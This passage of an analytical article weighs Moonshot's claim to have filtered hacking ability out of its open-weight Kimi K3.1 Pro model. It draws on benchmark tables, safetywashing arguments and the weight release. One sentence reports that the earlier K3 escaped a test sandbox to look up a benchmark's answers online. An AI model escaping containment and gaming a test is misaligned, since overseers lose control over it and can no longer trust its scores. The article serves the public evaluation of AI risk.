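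The argument about defenders has some merit, because a hospital that can't send its code to an outside company could run an open-weight model on its own computers. But an attacker could run the same model. Which side gains more depends partly on how quickly people fix the flaws they find, and it can't be determined from Moonshot's scores.

Maier objects that the comparison with closed models rests on an internal test and can't be checked from outside. That is true of xdev-bench-hard, for which Moonshot's table gives no closed-model scores, but the table also has two other hacking tests.

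| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

These scores support the claim that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend the absolute frontier. They support the claim about three months less clearly, because the leading American models' July average of 76.2% on ExploitBench is only slightly above the score Moonshot reports for K3.1 Pro in October.

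A three-month lag would also be small by recent standards. The Decoder reports that the British AI Security Institute had earlier estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. A developer could stay behind the frontier, as Moonshot promises, and still help narrow the gap.

A more serious problem is that most attackers can't use the frontier models as tested. TechInformed notes that the public versions of the American models have safeguards that were off in the July tests. Someone who asks a closed model for a working attack may get a refusal, and the company can close the account. K3.1 Pro runs on the user's own computers, where nobody monitors its use. It could therefore be weaker than every leading closed model and still be the most useful one available to a particular criminal. DeepSeek's open model scored one task higher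 on Moonshot's test, which makes this less likely, though one task is weak evidence.

Moonshot hasn't published ExploitBench or ExploitGym scores for the unfiltered version of its model, so it isn't clear that it needed the filter to keep its promise. If the unfiltered version also trailed the closed models, Moonshot could have released it and still kept its promise, and the filter would be an extra precaution.

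### Is this safetywashing?

"Safetywashing" means presenting something as a safety measure when it does little to make anyone safer. It is easy to argue that the word applies here, because Moonshot's new model solves more than twice as many of the company's hacking tasks as the previous one, yet much of the news coverage was about restraint. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* treats the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% as evidence that the method works and doesn't mention that the previous model, K3, scored 33.3%. Its readers would probably think the new model was worse at hacking than the old one.

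Moonshot also had reasons to want such coverage. Constantin notes that K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test sandbox to look for a benchmark's answers online, and that the company was under pressure from Washington. According to The Indian Express, a week before the launch China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or help find vulnerabilities. These events would also give a sincere company reasons to filter, so they don't show that the filtering was insincere.

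However, the most damaging figure, that the filter prevented only a sixth of the improvement, comes from scores that Moonshot itself published. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have written only that it had "rigorously filtered" its data, as others have. If developers learn that only specific disclosures bring accusations, they will write vague ones.

Whether the measures "reduced" the danger depends on the comparison. K3.1 Pro is probably a little less capable of hacking than the version Moonshot could have released, but it is far more capable than the open-weight models Moonshot had already released. Moonshot was entitled to make the first comparison, and by publishing K3's score, it lets readers make the second. The charge of safetywashing therefore seems unfair to the disclosure as a whole, but justified against anyone who quotes only the 9.5-point drop.

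A more serious criticism is that Moonshot chose how much risk to accept and released the model before anyone else could check its hacking scores. Moonshot may have reported the small reduction honestly and still been wrong to think it was enough.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as it had promised. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they became available on Wednesday 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the release the next day. The licence lets people modify and further train the model, so anyone with the means can legally try to teach it the security material that Moonshot removed.

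Few people can run Moonshot's model, which limits who can check the company's claims. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 reports that its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Almost no home computer could run it, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could.

As of 5 November, there seems to be no technical report on K3.1 Pro and no independent test of its hacking ability. The independent evidence so far is about general ability. Agent Arena, a ranking based on over 17,500 real working sessions with AI agents, placed the model first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

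The British and American institutes could repeat their July tests on the new weights. They could run ExploitBench and also check whether the model refuses to help with attacks, since NIST reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting them. This would show how dangerous the released model is, but not what the filtering achieved. To measure that, someone outside Moonshot would need access to the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot has good reason not to release that version publicly, but it could let an institute test it in private.
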